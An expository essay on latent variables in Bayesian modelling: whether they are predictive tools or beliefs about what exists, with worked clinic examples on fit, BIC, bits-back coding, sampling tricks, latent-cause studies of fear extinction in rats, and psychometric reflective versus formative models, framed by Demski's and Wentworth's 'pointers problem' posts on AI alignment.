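# Latent variables in Bayesian models: predictive tools or beliefs about what exists

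## Latent variables and two ways of using them

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model whose value nobody observes directly. Intelligence is a latent variable in a model of test scores, and a disease is one in a model of symptoms. The scores and symptoms are observed variables, which researchers record and use to infer what they can about the latent one. Nearly every science uses latent variables. People who distrust them use them too, since the error term in an ordinary regression equation is a variable that nobody has measured, as Bollen (2002) points out in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*.

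A researcher may put a latent variable into a model for two different reasons. She may find that the model predicts better with it, is shorter, or takes less time to compute. Or she may believe that the thing exists. Many researchers would give both reasons and see no need to separate them, which is probably fine for most forecasting work. The distinction matters more to someone who treats her model as a statement of what she believes, and more still to someone who cares about the latent variable itself, as a patient cares about being rid of a disease.

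### Degrees of belief

People who treat a probability model as a statement of belief are, roughly, Bayesians. A Bayesian holds beliefs in degrees and expresses them as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two rules that most Bayesians accept.

The first rule covers beliefs at a single time. Exactly one of the listed possibilities must hold, each has a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of any broader claim is the sum of the numbers for the possibilities in which the claim is true.

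The second rule covers new evidence. The Bayesian drops every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. This is what "updating" means. If one possibility was twice as likely as another, and the evidence is compatible with both, it is still twice as likely afterwards. (Neither rule fixes the numbers one starts with, and Bayesians have a long-running disagreement about what does.)

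### A condition and three symptoms

Suppose half the people who come to a clinic have a condition, D. Someone with D has each of three symptoms with probability 0.8, and someone without D has each of them with probability 0.2. Among people with D, the symptoms occur independently of one another, and the same is true among people without D. The clinic records the symptoms but has no test for D, so D is the latent variable.

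We can write a patient's symptoms as three digits, so that 110 means the first two are present and the third is absent. Each of the eight possible patterns can occur with or without D, which makes sixteen possibilities. The *joint distribution* of the four variables gives the probability of each possibility. Each probability is a product of four numbers, such as 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 for 110 with D and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016 for 110 without D.

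| Symptoms | With D | Without D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.256 | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| 110, 101, 011 (each) | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 100, 010, 001 (each) | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.08 |
| 000 | 0.004 | 0.256 | 0.26 |

The two middle columns give the joint distribution. The last column adds them to give the *marginal distribution* of the symptoms, which is the probability of each pattern with the latent variable summed out. Patterns 111 and 000 have probability 0.26 each, and the six mixed patterns have 0.08 each. The clinic's files provide direct evidence only about this last column, however many patients they cover. The column doesn't show which patients are likely to have D. A patient with two symptoms probably has it and a patient with one symptom probably does not, but both patterns have probability 0.08.

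The symptoms are related. Each has probability 0.5 overall, so if they were independent, every pattern would have probability 0.125, and any two symptoms would occur together with probability 0.25. Instead, any two occur together with probability 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34.

When a patient reports the first symptom, the Bayesian sets the probability of every pattern that begins with 0 to zero. The remaining entries add up to 0.5, so she doubles each of them. Those in the "With D" column added up to 0.4 and now add up to 0.8, so her probability for D rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her probability for the second symptom also rises, from 0.5 to 0.68. She has observed neither D nor the second symptom, and could check only the second symptom by asking the patient.

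### Local independence

If she somehow knew that the patient had D, the first symptom would be no news at all about the second, whose probability would be 0.8 with or without it. That is *local independence*, the assumption that the observed variables are independent of one another once the latent variable is fixed. For observed variables Y₁ to Y_K and a latent variable η it says

P(Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_K | η) = P(Y₁ | η) × P(Y₂ | η) × … × P(Y_K | η),

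where the upright bar means "given". Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe the whole business of latent variable analysis as a search for variables that make this equation true of a given set of observations. When some dependence is left over, the usual conclusion is that the model needs another latent variable.

Latent variables come in several sorts. One line each will do for the sorts that matter most:

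- **A latent class** sorts cases into separate groups, as D does: a patient has it or does not.
- **A continuous factor** comes in degrees. General intelligence is the standard case, where a person with more of it tends to score higher on every test in a battery.
- **A mixture component** is the source from which an observation came. Take a file of adult heights from which the column for sex is missing: each height belongs to one of two overlapping bell curves, and which curve it belongs to is the latent variable. (Strictly, latent classes are mixture components too, since the clinic's patients are a mixture of two groups.)

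Some statisticians go further and *define* a latent variable as whatever secures local independence. Bollen thinks this excludes too much. He considers a questionnaire on morale and sense of belonging in which a person's answer to one question influences their answer to the next. The answers then stay correlated even among people with the same morale and the same sense of belonging, so neither would be a latent variable on the strict definition. Both would qualify without that influence, and it seems odd for their status to depend on it.

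By his own definition, a variable is latent if the sample at hand contains no values for it. Temperature was latent until there were accurate thermometers. In this sense, "latent" describes the state of somebody's data and doesn't imply that the variable is real or imaginary.

### Observing a value and setting it

The conclusions discussed so far come from observing a variable's value, which is different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an *intervention* as setting a variable's value by a process that overrides its usual causes without changing the other causal processes in the system.

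The entry's example is a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. A passer-by who sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on, but someone who has just poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match cannot, because that flame does not depend on the gas. The kerosene flame still cooks the meat, since intervening on a variable affects whatever it influences, but not its normal causes. Randomised drug trials use the same idea. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, so a patient's education or health insurance, which would ordinarily affect this, has no influence on it within the trial.

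A doctor might give every patient a pill that reliably removes the first symptom. If D causes the symptoms, the absence of that symptom is evidence against D in an untreated patient but not in a treated one. This conclusion depends on the causal assumption, which is not in the table. The table lists only how often combinations of values occur, so predicting the result of an intervention requires adding a causal claim to it.

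### Demski's distinction

In January 2021 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gave a Bayesian version of the distinction between the two reasons for using a latent variable. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) starts with two diagrams of the same five correlated variables. In the first, every variable has a direct link to every other, and these links account for all the correlations. In the second, a sixth, unobserved variable accounts for the correlations instead. When should one prefer the second?

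Considered as a practical matter, he says, people tend to prefer a model with a latent variable when

- it fits the data better, or at least equally well;
- the extra variable makes the description of the model simpler;
- the model runs faster, or at any rate at a tolerable computational cost.

All of these are virtues of the model, and one could check them without deciding whether the sixth variable stands for anything. If someone keeps a latent variable for these reasons alone, it is a *predictive tool* (Demski's word is "pragmatic"). *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introductory essay on how minds represent concepts, similarly describes latent variables in their most general form as a way to compress the observed data, without claiming that the variables explain the data.

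But when the question is what exists, Demski writes, it seems that we should posit latent variables only when they are really there. Positing one is then an *ontological commitment*, a belief that the variable stands for something in the world. According to Demski, a Bayesian who uses the second diagram instead of the first believes that the sixth variable is an "extra fact which can in principle vary independently of the other variables".

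Demski adds that he means "independently" in the logical sense, not the probabilistic one. Probabilistically, D depends strongly on the symptoms, since a patient with the pattern 111 almost certainly has it. Logical independence requires only that D could be present or absent while all the symptoms stay the same. The table meets that requirement because none of its entries is zero, and even 111 without D has probability 0.004.

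Suppose two patients both show the pattern 110. A doctor who regards D as a predictive tool uses it to guess the next symptom from the last. For this doctor, the patients' files may already contain everything there is to know about their condition. A doctor who believes D exists thinks one patient may have it and the other may not. For this second doctor, that would be a real difference between the patients, even though the files do not contain it and even if nobody ever found a way to detect it.

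The question is much older than Demski's post. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues asked whether a latent variable stands for a real entity or is a "useful fiction". The use of latent variables goes back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence tests, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether they are real. Some of those Bollen cites treat factors as hypothetical constructs that researchers put together, while others hold that a trait such as self-esteem is real whatever one thinks of the construct named after it. Bollen prefers to leave the question open and suspects that it may have no answer.

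Demski went further because he was trying to clear up confusion about an earlier post, Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem: Human Values Are A Function Of Humans' Latent Variables* (2020), which is about what it would take for an AI system to pursue the things that people value. Wentworth starts from the idea that people mostly value things other than their own sense data, such as trees, other people, and the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. A mind infers these things from what reaches the eyes and ears, so they are latent variables in the sense used here. People also want these variables to actually have the right values, not just to believe that they do. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the problem of saying what in the world, if anything, such variables correspond to.

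The two reasons for having a latent variable conflict here. Demski supposes that the brain's habits of positing hidden things evolved under criteria much like his practical ones. If so, a person may have a variable because it is convenient for prediction, and then come to care, perhaps a great deal, about its value. The practical criteria don't guarantee that the variable corresponds to anything real, so the person might care about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts.

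The problem becomes serious when someone else wants to help. The helper might predict everything the person can observe, and do so better than the person does, without having the variable in its own model. For example, an AI might understand every symptom of depression and how each contributes to the others, yet have no concept of depression. It could not simply look up the value that the person wants changed.

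The doctor who believes in D and the doctor who merely finds it useful both give it a probability of 0.5, so it is not obvious whether a Bayesian can keep the two attitudes apart. It is also not obvious what evidence could favour one attitude over the other if all the evidence consists of symptoms. And if a variable that somebody cares about turns out to have been only a convenience, what should she, or anyone who wants to help her, try to bring about?

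## Practical reasons for adding a latent variable

*The Pointers Problem* gives better fit, a shorter description and faster computation as the practical reasons for adding a latent variable. We can quantify each one, using the clinic's patients as the example for most of the calculations.

### Fit and the number of parameters

A *free parameter* is a number in a model that has to be estimated from the data. Suppose the clinic records n symptoms, each present or absent, so that there are 2ⁿ possible patterns. An unrestricted table of their probabilities has 2ⁿ − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. A model with one binary latent variable, D, has 2n + 1 free parameters, which are the share of patients who have D and two probabilities for each symptom, one for patients with D and one for patients without it.

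| Symptoms | Unrestricted table | One binary latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 41 |

With three symptoms, the latent variable doesn't reduce the number of parameters. (The example in the previous section needs just three because it gives every symptom the same probabilities.) The reduction starts at four symptoms and soon becomes enormous. Other restrictions also reduce the number. If we drop D and link the symptoms directly, but only in pairs, we need 15 parameters for five symptoms and 210 for twenty. So the number of parameters is a reason to restrict the table somehow, and a latent variable is one way to do it.

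The latent variable's advantage in fit appears in predictions for new patients. On the data already collected, a model with a latent variable can at best match the unrestricted table, which can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly.

Suppose a Bayesian starts by treating every possible probability table for twenty symptoms as equally plausible, and then reads 1,000 patient files. Her probability that the next patient has a given pattern is the number of times she has seen it plus one, divided by 1,000 + 1,048,576. A pattern she has seen once gets about two chances in a million and a pattern she has never seen gets about one, so she has learned almost nothing. With the latent-class model, she would estimate each of forty symptom rates from about 500 patients, and her predictions would already be good if the model was roughly right.

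The *marginal likelihood* turns this into a score. It is the probability that a model M gives to the whole data set before anyone has fitted the parameters θ, averaged over the prior distribution for them:

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ.

A model's marginal likelihood can also be calculated by predicting the first patient, updating, predicting the second, and so on, then multiplying the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened. A model with a million free parameters can fit almost any data set, so it spreads its probability over many possible data sets and gives little to the one observed. A smaller model concentrates its probability on fewer data sets, so its marginal likelihood is higher if the observed data are among them and much lower if they are not. A Bayesian compares two models by multiplying their prior odds by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods,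 so she needs no separate rule favouring simplicity.

The integral is often hard to compute, and many researchers use the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) as an approximation for large samples. For k parameters, N patients and a highest achievable likelihood L,

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L,

and lower is better. With five symptoms and 1,000 patients, the first term is 214 for the unrestricted table and 76 for the latent-class model, a difference of 138. If the patients really do fall into two groups with local independence, the table's twenty surplus parameters will still improve its second term by about 20, because they fit some of the noise. The latent-class model therefore wins by about 118.

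If the latent-class model were wrong, the table would score better once there were enough patients. Suppose one symptom also brings on another, so the latent-class model gives each patient's pattern about 1% less probability than the best table would. The resulting loss in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the penalty on the table grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the table overtakes the latent-class model at roughly 8,000 patients. BIC is also a rougher guide here than in ordinary regression, because the approximation breaks down when the two groups have nearly the same symptom rates. Whether a better score is also evidence that D exists is a separate question.

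### Description length

The second reason for adding a latent variable is that it can shorten the description of the data. Suppose the clinic wants to send its files to a hospital in as few bits as possible, and both have the same model. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the average message length in bits can't be less than the average of −log₂ of the probability of what is sent. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, note that standard coding methods come within about two bits of this limit for a whole sequence, so the excess is negligible for a long file.

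Pattern 111 has probability 0.26, so it should take −log₂ 0.26 = 1.943 bits to encode. But a code that uses the latent-class model directly has to send a value for D first, and then the symptoms given that value. Sending 111 this way takes 1.966 bits if the value is "with D" (joint probability 0.256) and 7.966 bits if it is "without D" (joint probability 0.004). Either way, the extra bits encode a value of D that the hospital didn't ask for and the clinic doesn't know.

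*Bits-back coding* recovers the extra bits used to send the latent variable. Townsend and colleagues trace the idea to Wallace in 1990 and to Hinton and van Camp in 1993, who presented it as a thought experiment. The clinic needs something else to send whose bits look random, such as a letter that has already been compressed.

1. It works out the probability of D given the symptoms. For 111 this is 0.256/0.26, or 0.985.
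2. It uses some bits of the letter to choose a value for D, in such a way that "with D" comes up with probability 0.985. The clinic removes these bits from the letter.
3. It sends the chosen value and the symptoms, using the model.

The hospital decodes D and the symptoms. It can now work out the same 0.985, and from the value of D it can reconstruct which bits of the letter led the clinic to choose it. It therefore receives those bits without the clinic having sent them separately. (The easiest case to picture is a pattern that leaves D at fifty-fifty. The clinic sets D to the next bit of the letter, and the hospital reads that bit off D.)

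| Pattern 111 | With D | Without D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing this value | 0.9846 | 0.0154 | |
| Cost of sending D and the symptoms | 1.9658 | 7.9658 | 2.0581 |
| Bits of the letter recovered | 0.0224 | 6.0224 | 0.1147 |
| Net cost | 1.9434 | 1.9434 | 1.9434 |

On average the clinic pays 2.058 bits and recovers 0.115, which leaves 1.943, exactly the cost of 111 under the marginal distribution. The net cost is in fact the same whichever value the clinic chooses, because

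−log₂ P(111, D) + log₂ P(D | 111) = −log₂ P(111),

which is the definition of conditional probability written in logarithms. The recovered amount is larger when the symptoms say less about D. For 110, where D has probability 0.8, the clinic pays 4.366 bits on average and recovers 0.722, for a net cost of 3.644 = −log₂ 0.08.

So encoding the value of the latent variable adds nothing to the final code length. A clinic that used only the marginal distribution, without D, would need the same number of bits per patient. But D can shorten the description of the model. A common approximation uses ½ log₂ N bits for each parameter, which is about 5 bits for 1,000 patients. With five symptoms, the latent-class model has twenty fewer parameters than an unrestricted model, so it saves about 100 bits. This is the BIC difference of 138 expressed in bits. For a Bayesian, fit and description length are therefore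 very nearly the same reason for adding a latent variable.

In the clinic example, nobody would code through D instead of using the marginal distribution directly. But *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) explains that in models that use neural networks, the marginal is typically too hard to compute, while the probability of the latent values and the probability of the data given those values are both easy to compute. Townsend and colleagues tested coding through latent variables on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. With 40 latent numbers for each black-and-white image, their model compressed the images to 0.19 bits per pixel, against 0.25 for bz2, the best of the general-purpose programs in the comparison. On the greyscale images, with 50 latent numbers, the difference was much smaller (1.41 against 1.42).

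The saving depends on several conditions. A clinic with a single file and no letter recovers no bits, so it must use the full number needed to encode the data and the latent value together. With many files, each encoded file can serve as the "letter" for the next, so only the start requires extra bits, about 400 for Townsend and colleagues. The clinic also needs the correct probability of the latent value given the data, and large models only approximate it. The message then grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) shows how to shrink this excess towards zero with more computation. The network's parameters, which may number many thousands, must also be sent, so the method shortens the total message only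 for a large collection.

### Speed

A latent variable can make a model quicker to run. To find the probability of a pattern of twenty symptoms, the latent-class model multiplies 21 numbers for patients with D, multiplies 21 for patients without it, and adds the two products. A model that instead links the symptoms in pairs generally has to divide by a sum over all 1,048,576 possible patterns.

Statisticians also add variables to models that were complete without them, to help them draw random samples from a distribution. Bayesians usually rely on such samples when a posterior distribution (their probabilities after seeing the data) has no convenient formula. With enough samples, they can estimate averages and ranges directly.

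*Bayesian analysis of binary and polychotomous response data* (Albert and Chib, 1993) applied this trick, called *data augmentation*, to yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the clinic wants to know how dose and age affect recovery. The *probit model* gives each patient a score, a weighted sum of her dose and age, and sets her probability of recovery to Φ(score), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the score. The clinic wants to learn the weights, but their posterior distribution has no standard form.

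*The probit model*, a section of a Bayesian econometrics textbook, describes the version with a latent variable. Each patient has an unobserved number, equal to her score plus noise from a standard bell curve, and she recovers if that number is above zero. Sampling then alternates between two easy steps.

1. Given the current weights, draw a latent number for each patient from the bell curve centred on her score. Accept only positive numbers for patients who recovered, and only numbers at or below zero for those who did not.
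2. Given these latent numbers, treat them as if they were measurements. The problem is now an ordinary linear regression, and with a suitable prior the weights have a normal distribution. Draw new weights from it.

After many rounds, the clinic keeps the weights and discards the latent numbers. The weights follow the posterior distribution of the original model, because integrating out the latent numbers recovers that model. For example, a patient with a score of 0.5 has a latent number above zero with probability 0.69, which equals Φ(0.5), the probability in the original model.

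A toxicologist who uses the same model for insects and poison may take the latent number more seriously and think of it as the amount by which the dose exceeds the insect's tolerance, since tolerance seems like something an insect could have. The algorithm runs the same way whether or not its user thinks the number describes something real.

Slice sampling uses a variable that is harder to take seriously. Say we want samples of x from a distribution whose density is proportional to some function f(x), which we can compute at any point although we can't compute the total area Z beneath it. Neal (2000), in *Slice Sampling*, adds a second variable, y, and spreads probability evenly over the region between the curve and the axis. The joint density of x and y is 1/Z wherever 0 < y < f(x), and zero elsewhere. Summing out y gives

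p(x) = ∫ (1/Z) dy from 0 to f(x) = f(x)/Z,

so x has the distribution we wanted all along.

We can try the sampler on the clinic's marginal distribution. Eight patterns don't require a sampler, but they make the steps easy to check. In a bar chart of the distribution, 111 and 000 each have a bar of height 0.26, and the six mixed patterns each have a bar of height 0.08.

1. Start from some pattern, say 111, and pick a height at random between zero and the top of its bar.
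2. Find every pattern whose bar is taller than that height. This set is the "slice". Below 0.08 it contains all eight patterns, and above 0.08 it contains only 111 and 000.
3. Pick a pattern from the slice, with equal chances for each. Forget the height and begin again.

If the current pattern is 111 or 000, the height falls below 0.08 with probability 0.08/0.26, or 0.31, and the next pattern is 111 with probability 0.385. If the current pattern is mixed, the slice always contains all eight patterns, so the probability is 0.125. When the current pattern follows the clinic's distribution, the next pattern is 111 with probability 0.52 × 0.385 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.26, which is the probability of 111 under that distribution.

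Finding the whole slice may be difficult when the variable is continuous. Much of Neal's paper is about how to search for a suitable interval around the current point and draw from the part of the slice inside it without distorting the distribution.

The height is a latent variable under every definition in the previous section that does not require local independence. It can differ between two patients who both show 111. *$MC^2$ Mixed Integer and Linear Programming* (2025) introduces a variable of this kind as an "auxiliary latent random variable". Yet nobody thinks the height is a real property of a patient. The sampler draws a new height at every step and discards it, and uses it only because two easy draws can replace a hard one.

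Extra variables don't always make sampling faster. Neal considers a method that adds one auxiliary variable for each of n observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The auxiliary variables confine each new value of the mean to a range of width about 1/n, while the posterior distribution is about 1/√n wide. The sampler has to cross the posterior in small random steps, which takes a number of rounds proportional to n, whereas a sampler without the extra variables would need one round.

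### Hidden causes in animal learning

Demski guessed that brains posit hidden things for much the same practical reasons. Experiments on fear provide some evidence on this. If a rat hears a tone followed by a shock a few times, it will freeze when it hears the tone. If the tone then keeps coming without the shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call *extinction*. But the fear tends to come back, either after some weeks (*spontaneous recovery*) or after a shock without the tone (*reinstatement*).

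Older theories of learning have trouble explaining this, because they assume the rat stores a single strength for the link between tone and shock. Extinction reduces that strength, so the learned response should not return.

According to the latent-cause theory, the rat groups its experiences under hidden causes and learns separately about each. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a new memory forms when the animal infers a new cause, and that an old memory changes when the animal attributes a new experience to the old cause. In ordinary extinction, the shocks stop abruptly. The rat infers a second cause, under which tones are harmless, and its memory of the first cause stays unchanged.

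The inference is Bayesian. The version in *Misclassification in memory modification in AppNL-G-F knock-in mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* uses a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, which makes an old cause more probable the more often it has been active and always leaves some probability for a new one. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that after three tones paired with shock, the old cause has prior probability 3/4 and a new cause 1/4. Suppose also that the probability of no shock is 0.1 under the old cause and 0.5 under a new one, about which the rat knows nothing. If no shock comes, multiplying each prior by the matching probability of no shock gives 0.075 and 0.125, so the new cause has probability 0.63.

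Suppose instead that the shocks have gradually become less frequent. After ten tones the old cause has prior probability 10/11, and the rat has learned that a tone under this cause has a 0.4 chance of coming without a shock. A tone without a shock then raises the probability of a new cause to only 0.11. The rat attributes nearly all of the experience to the old cause, so the old fear memory weakens.

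Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this idea on rats. On the first day each rat heard three 20-second tones, each ending in a foot-shock. On the second day it heard 24 more, and the experimenters divided the rats into three groups:

- The standard group got no shocks (16 rats in the first experiment, 8 in the second).
- The gradual group got shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that the gaps grew longer (16 and 12 rats).
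- The reverse group got shocks on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that the gaps mostly grew shorter (15 and 12 rats).

Every rat heard the last nine tones without shocks. In the first experiment, the rats heard the tone again after thirty days. In the second, they got two shocks without a tone on the day after extinction and were tested a day later. The table gives the percentage of time the rats spent frozen during the last four tones of extinction and the four tones of the test.

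| Group | Thirty-day wait: end of extinction | Thirty-day wait: test | Unannounced shocks: end of extinction | Unannounced shocks: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The reverse group is the most informative comparison. Those rats had just as many shocks during extinction and their fear still came back, so the order of the shocks must have mattered.

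The result of the second experiment is fairly striking. The first experiment's result is weaker, because the differences at the test are modest and part of the gradual group's fall comes from its higher starting point. The rats in the first experiment were also tested one day after extinction, and the gradual group froze more than the standard group. In *Corrigendum*, published after they found an error in the analysis, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that freezing had risen between the end of extinction and this test in both groups that got shocks. The thirty-day result still held after the correction, but the title's phrase "prevents the return of fear" is a strong claim, since some fear returned within a day.

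Later work on rats mostly supports the theory. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer, lowering them from 0.8 milliamperes in training to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days before stopping them. Across six experiments, 46 rats that had gradual extinction showed about 0.9 standard deviations less spontaneous recovery than 47 that had standard extinction. Giving the same shocks in scrambled order did not help, and neither did dropping straight to the weakest one.

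The advantage reversed when the experimenters moved the rats to a different chamber between training and extinction, or waited three weeks. The model they were testing had predicted that neither change would matter. Kennedy and colleagues point out that latent-cause theories in general can explain the reversal, since a new place is a surprise and may prompt the rat to infer a new cause. That is reasonable, but theories that can explain both outcomes get less support from either one.

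The evidence in people is poor. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2013 shock schedules with 108 participants in *The effect of gradual extinction training*. Their results were inconclusive because extinction failed in both groups that received shocks. Participants may have spotted the pattern. Earlier human studies had conflicting results.

There is also a rival explanation that does without hidden causes. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, suggest that an animal stores how often a reward has been *preceded* by a cue, and works out its expectation from that by Bayes' rule:

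P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue).

During extinction, the rate of rewards drops to zero, and the expectation drops with it. The stored quantity stays the same because only a reward can change it. The behaviour returns when rewards return, and this account doesn't require a second cause to explain that.

To test the two theories against each other, Jeong and colleagues trained mice on two tones that each signalled sugar water half the time. Some of the mice then had five daily sessions of the first tone without reward, followed by sessions of only the second tone, still rewarded half the time. If the latent-cause theory is right, the five unrewarded sessions should have led the mice to infer a new cause, which would have protected the old memory and let them relearn the first tone quickly. The rival theory holds that rewards arriving without the first tone erase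 the memory of it, so the mice should have relearned it slowly, and they did. The study tested reward learning, so it doesn't overturn the fear experiments, but it does show that a recovered response is not by itself evidence of a hidden cause.

If the latent-cause theory is right about the rats, it supports Demski's guess about use. Gershman and colleagues remark in the 2013 paper that a rat which infers a new cause at the start of ordinary extinction is correct, since the experimenter has changed the rule. But the experimenter also changed the rule for the gradual group, and by the end had stopped their shocks completely too. According to the theory, those rats kept using one cause while the standard group inferred a second, so the number of causes depended on how badly the old one predicted the shocks, and not simply on whether something hidden had changed. *A flexible and generalizable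 model of online latent-state learning* derives its hidden states from the assumption that the animal wants to predict outcomes efficiently.

The experiments can't show whether a rat believes, in any sense, that its hidden causes exist. Freezing measures how strongly the rat expects a shock. A brain that used the causes only to organize its predictions would produce the same freezing as one that treated them as additional facts about the world.

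## What it means to believe in a latent variable as an extra fact

A doctor who believes in D as an extra fact, in the sense of *The Pointers Problem*, thinks that the sixteen possibilities in the clinic's joint distribution are sixteen different states a patient could be in. A doctor who uses D only for prediction may write down the same sixteen probabilities but recognise only eight states, one for each pattern of symptoms.

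### Logical and probabilistic independence

D is *logically* independent of the symptoms, as Demski requires, but it would be *probabilistically* independent only if its probability were 50% whatever the symptoms turned out to be. Dividing each entry in the joint distribution by its row total gives the probability of D for each number of symptoms:

| Symptoms present | D present | D absent |
|---|---|---|
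| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

No entry is 50%, and none is 0% or 100%. Among 1,000 patients with all three symptoms, about 15 do not have D.

D can be an extra fact without being fully logically independent of the symptoms. Suppose nobody could have D without at least one symptom. That would rule out 000 with D and leave fifteen states, but D would still be an extra fact about everyone who had a symptom. D would stop being an extra fact only if every symptom pattern determined whether D was present, which would make D a function of the symptoms.

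The *conditional entropy* of D measures how far it is from being a function. This is the average number of bits it takes to tell someone whether a patient has D if they already know the symptoms:

H(D | symptoms) = −Σ P(symptoms, D) log₂ P(D | symptoms),

where the sum runs over all sixteen states. For the clinic it comes to 0.41 bits, compared with one bit for someone who doesn't know the symptoms. For a function of the symptoms it would be exactly zero.

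More symptoms would reduce the figure but not bring it to zero. Each symptom present multiplies the odds of D by four, and each one absent divides them by four. A patient with sixteen of twenty symptoms has twelve more present than absent, so the odds that she has D are 4¹², or about 17 million to one. A Bayesian can therefore be almost certain of a variable's value for nearly everyone and still regard it as an extra fact.

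### Variables that the observations settle

D differs from a patient's score, which is the number of symptoms she has, because two patients with the same symptoms can differ in D but must have the same score. Adding the score to the table therefore creates no new states. For example, the symptom pattern 110 always goes with a score of 2.

The strength of the correlation doesn't show this difference. The score has a correlation of 0.76 with each symptom, and D only 0.6.

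The two sorts of variable are easy to confuse, because a clinic could *define* its condition as having at least two of the three symptoms, and the defined condition would agree with D in about 90% of patients. But it would be a function of the symptoms, so a doctor who had recorded them correctly could not wonder whether the patient really had it.

The doctor's estimate of D is also a function of the symptoms. Under her model, every patient with the pattern 110 gets the same probability, 0.8. Borsboom and colleagues distinguish the latent variable in a model's equations from the estimate that researchers calculate, which is usually a weighted sum of scores and, they point out, is not latent.

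### Reflective and formative models

Psychologists have names for two ways of connecting a latent variable to its *indicators*, the observed variables that go with it. In a *reflective* model the indicators depend on the latent variable, and in a *formative* model the latent variable depends on the indicators. In the simplest versions, with straight-line relationships, the equations are

reflective: yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, for each indicator yᵢ

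formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ.

Here η is the latent variable, the λs and γs are weights, and ζ and the εs are residuals, each covering whatever the rest of its equation leaves out.

Borsboom and colleagues use dominance as an example of a reflective variable. A questionnaire might include statements about whether a person would make a good military leader and whether they try to control others. The model assumes that dominant people tend to agree with both statements because they are dominant. The clinic's model is also reflective, but it uses probabilities instead of straight lines.

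Their example of a formative model is socioeconomic status, which a researcher might build from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, and not the other way round. A reflective model implies that its indicators are correlated, since they share a cause, but a researcher could add up income and education even if they were uncorrelated.

An intervention can affect the score and D differently. If a patient with the pattern 110 takes the pill that removes the first symptom, her score immediately falls from 2 to 1, because the score is just the count of her symptoms. If D causes the symptoms, the pill doesn't change D.

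The formative equation includes a residual ζ, so two families with the same income, education and neighbourhood could still differ in status. Status is a function of its indicators only if the researcher drops the residual and defines status as the weighted sum. People probably do this in most everyday uses of an index.

Mixing up the two models can lead to odd claims about causes. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, gives an example from research that reduces many personality scores to five *principal components*. A principal component is a sum of the scores, weighted to vary as much as possible from person to person. Some personality researchers described the five components as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. Borsboom objects that a weighted sum of test scores can't cause the scores. Something else might cause them, and a reflective model could express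 that hypothesis. But when researchers tested a reflective five-factor model, it fitted badly, and they blamed the method used to test the model.

Borsboom also warns against assuming that the thing a score is supposed to measure has the same properties as the score. Scores put people in order by definition. The clinic's scores rank patients from 0 to 3, but D itself has no such order, since a patient either has it or doesn't.

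### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists drew much the same contrast in the 1940s, when many of them distrusted anything unobservable. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought their colleagues were using "intervening variable" for two different things. They proposed to keep the term for quantities that only summarise observations, and to call a concept a *hypothetical construct* if it involves an unobserved thing or process.

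MacCorquodale and Meehl's examples from physics are electrical resistance and the electron. To give the resistance of a wire is to state what current will flow at a given voltage. The electron is supposed to be an entity of some sort, and statements about it mean more than the observations that support them. They call this extra content "surplus meaning", a term borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

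They worked through an equation from Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of the time. Hull's "habit strength" measures how firmly an animal has learned a response, and he calculated it as

M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN)).

The experimenter controls w, the amount of the reward; t, its delay; t′, the time between the signal and the response; and N, the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl call the last bracket "cumulative reinforcement" and ask whether it exists. The question can only mean whether the equation fits the data. One could group the four factors in fifteen different ways, name the groups, and get fifteen equivalent sets of intervening variables.

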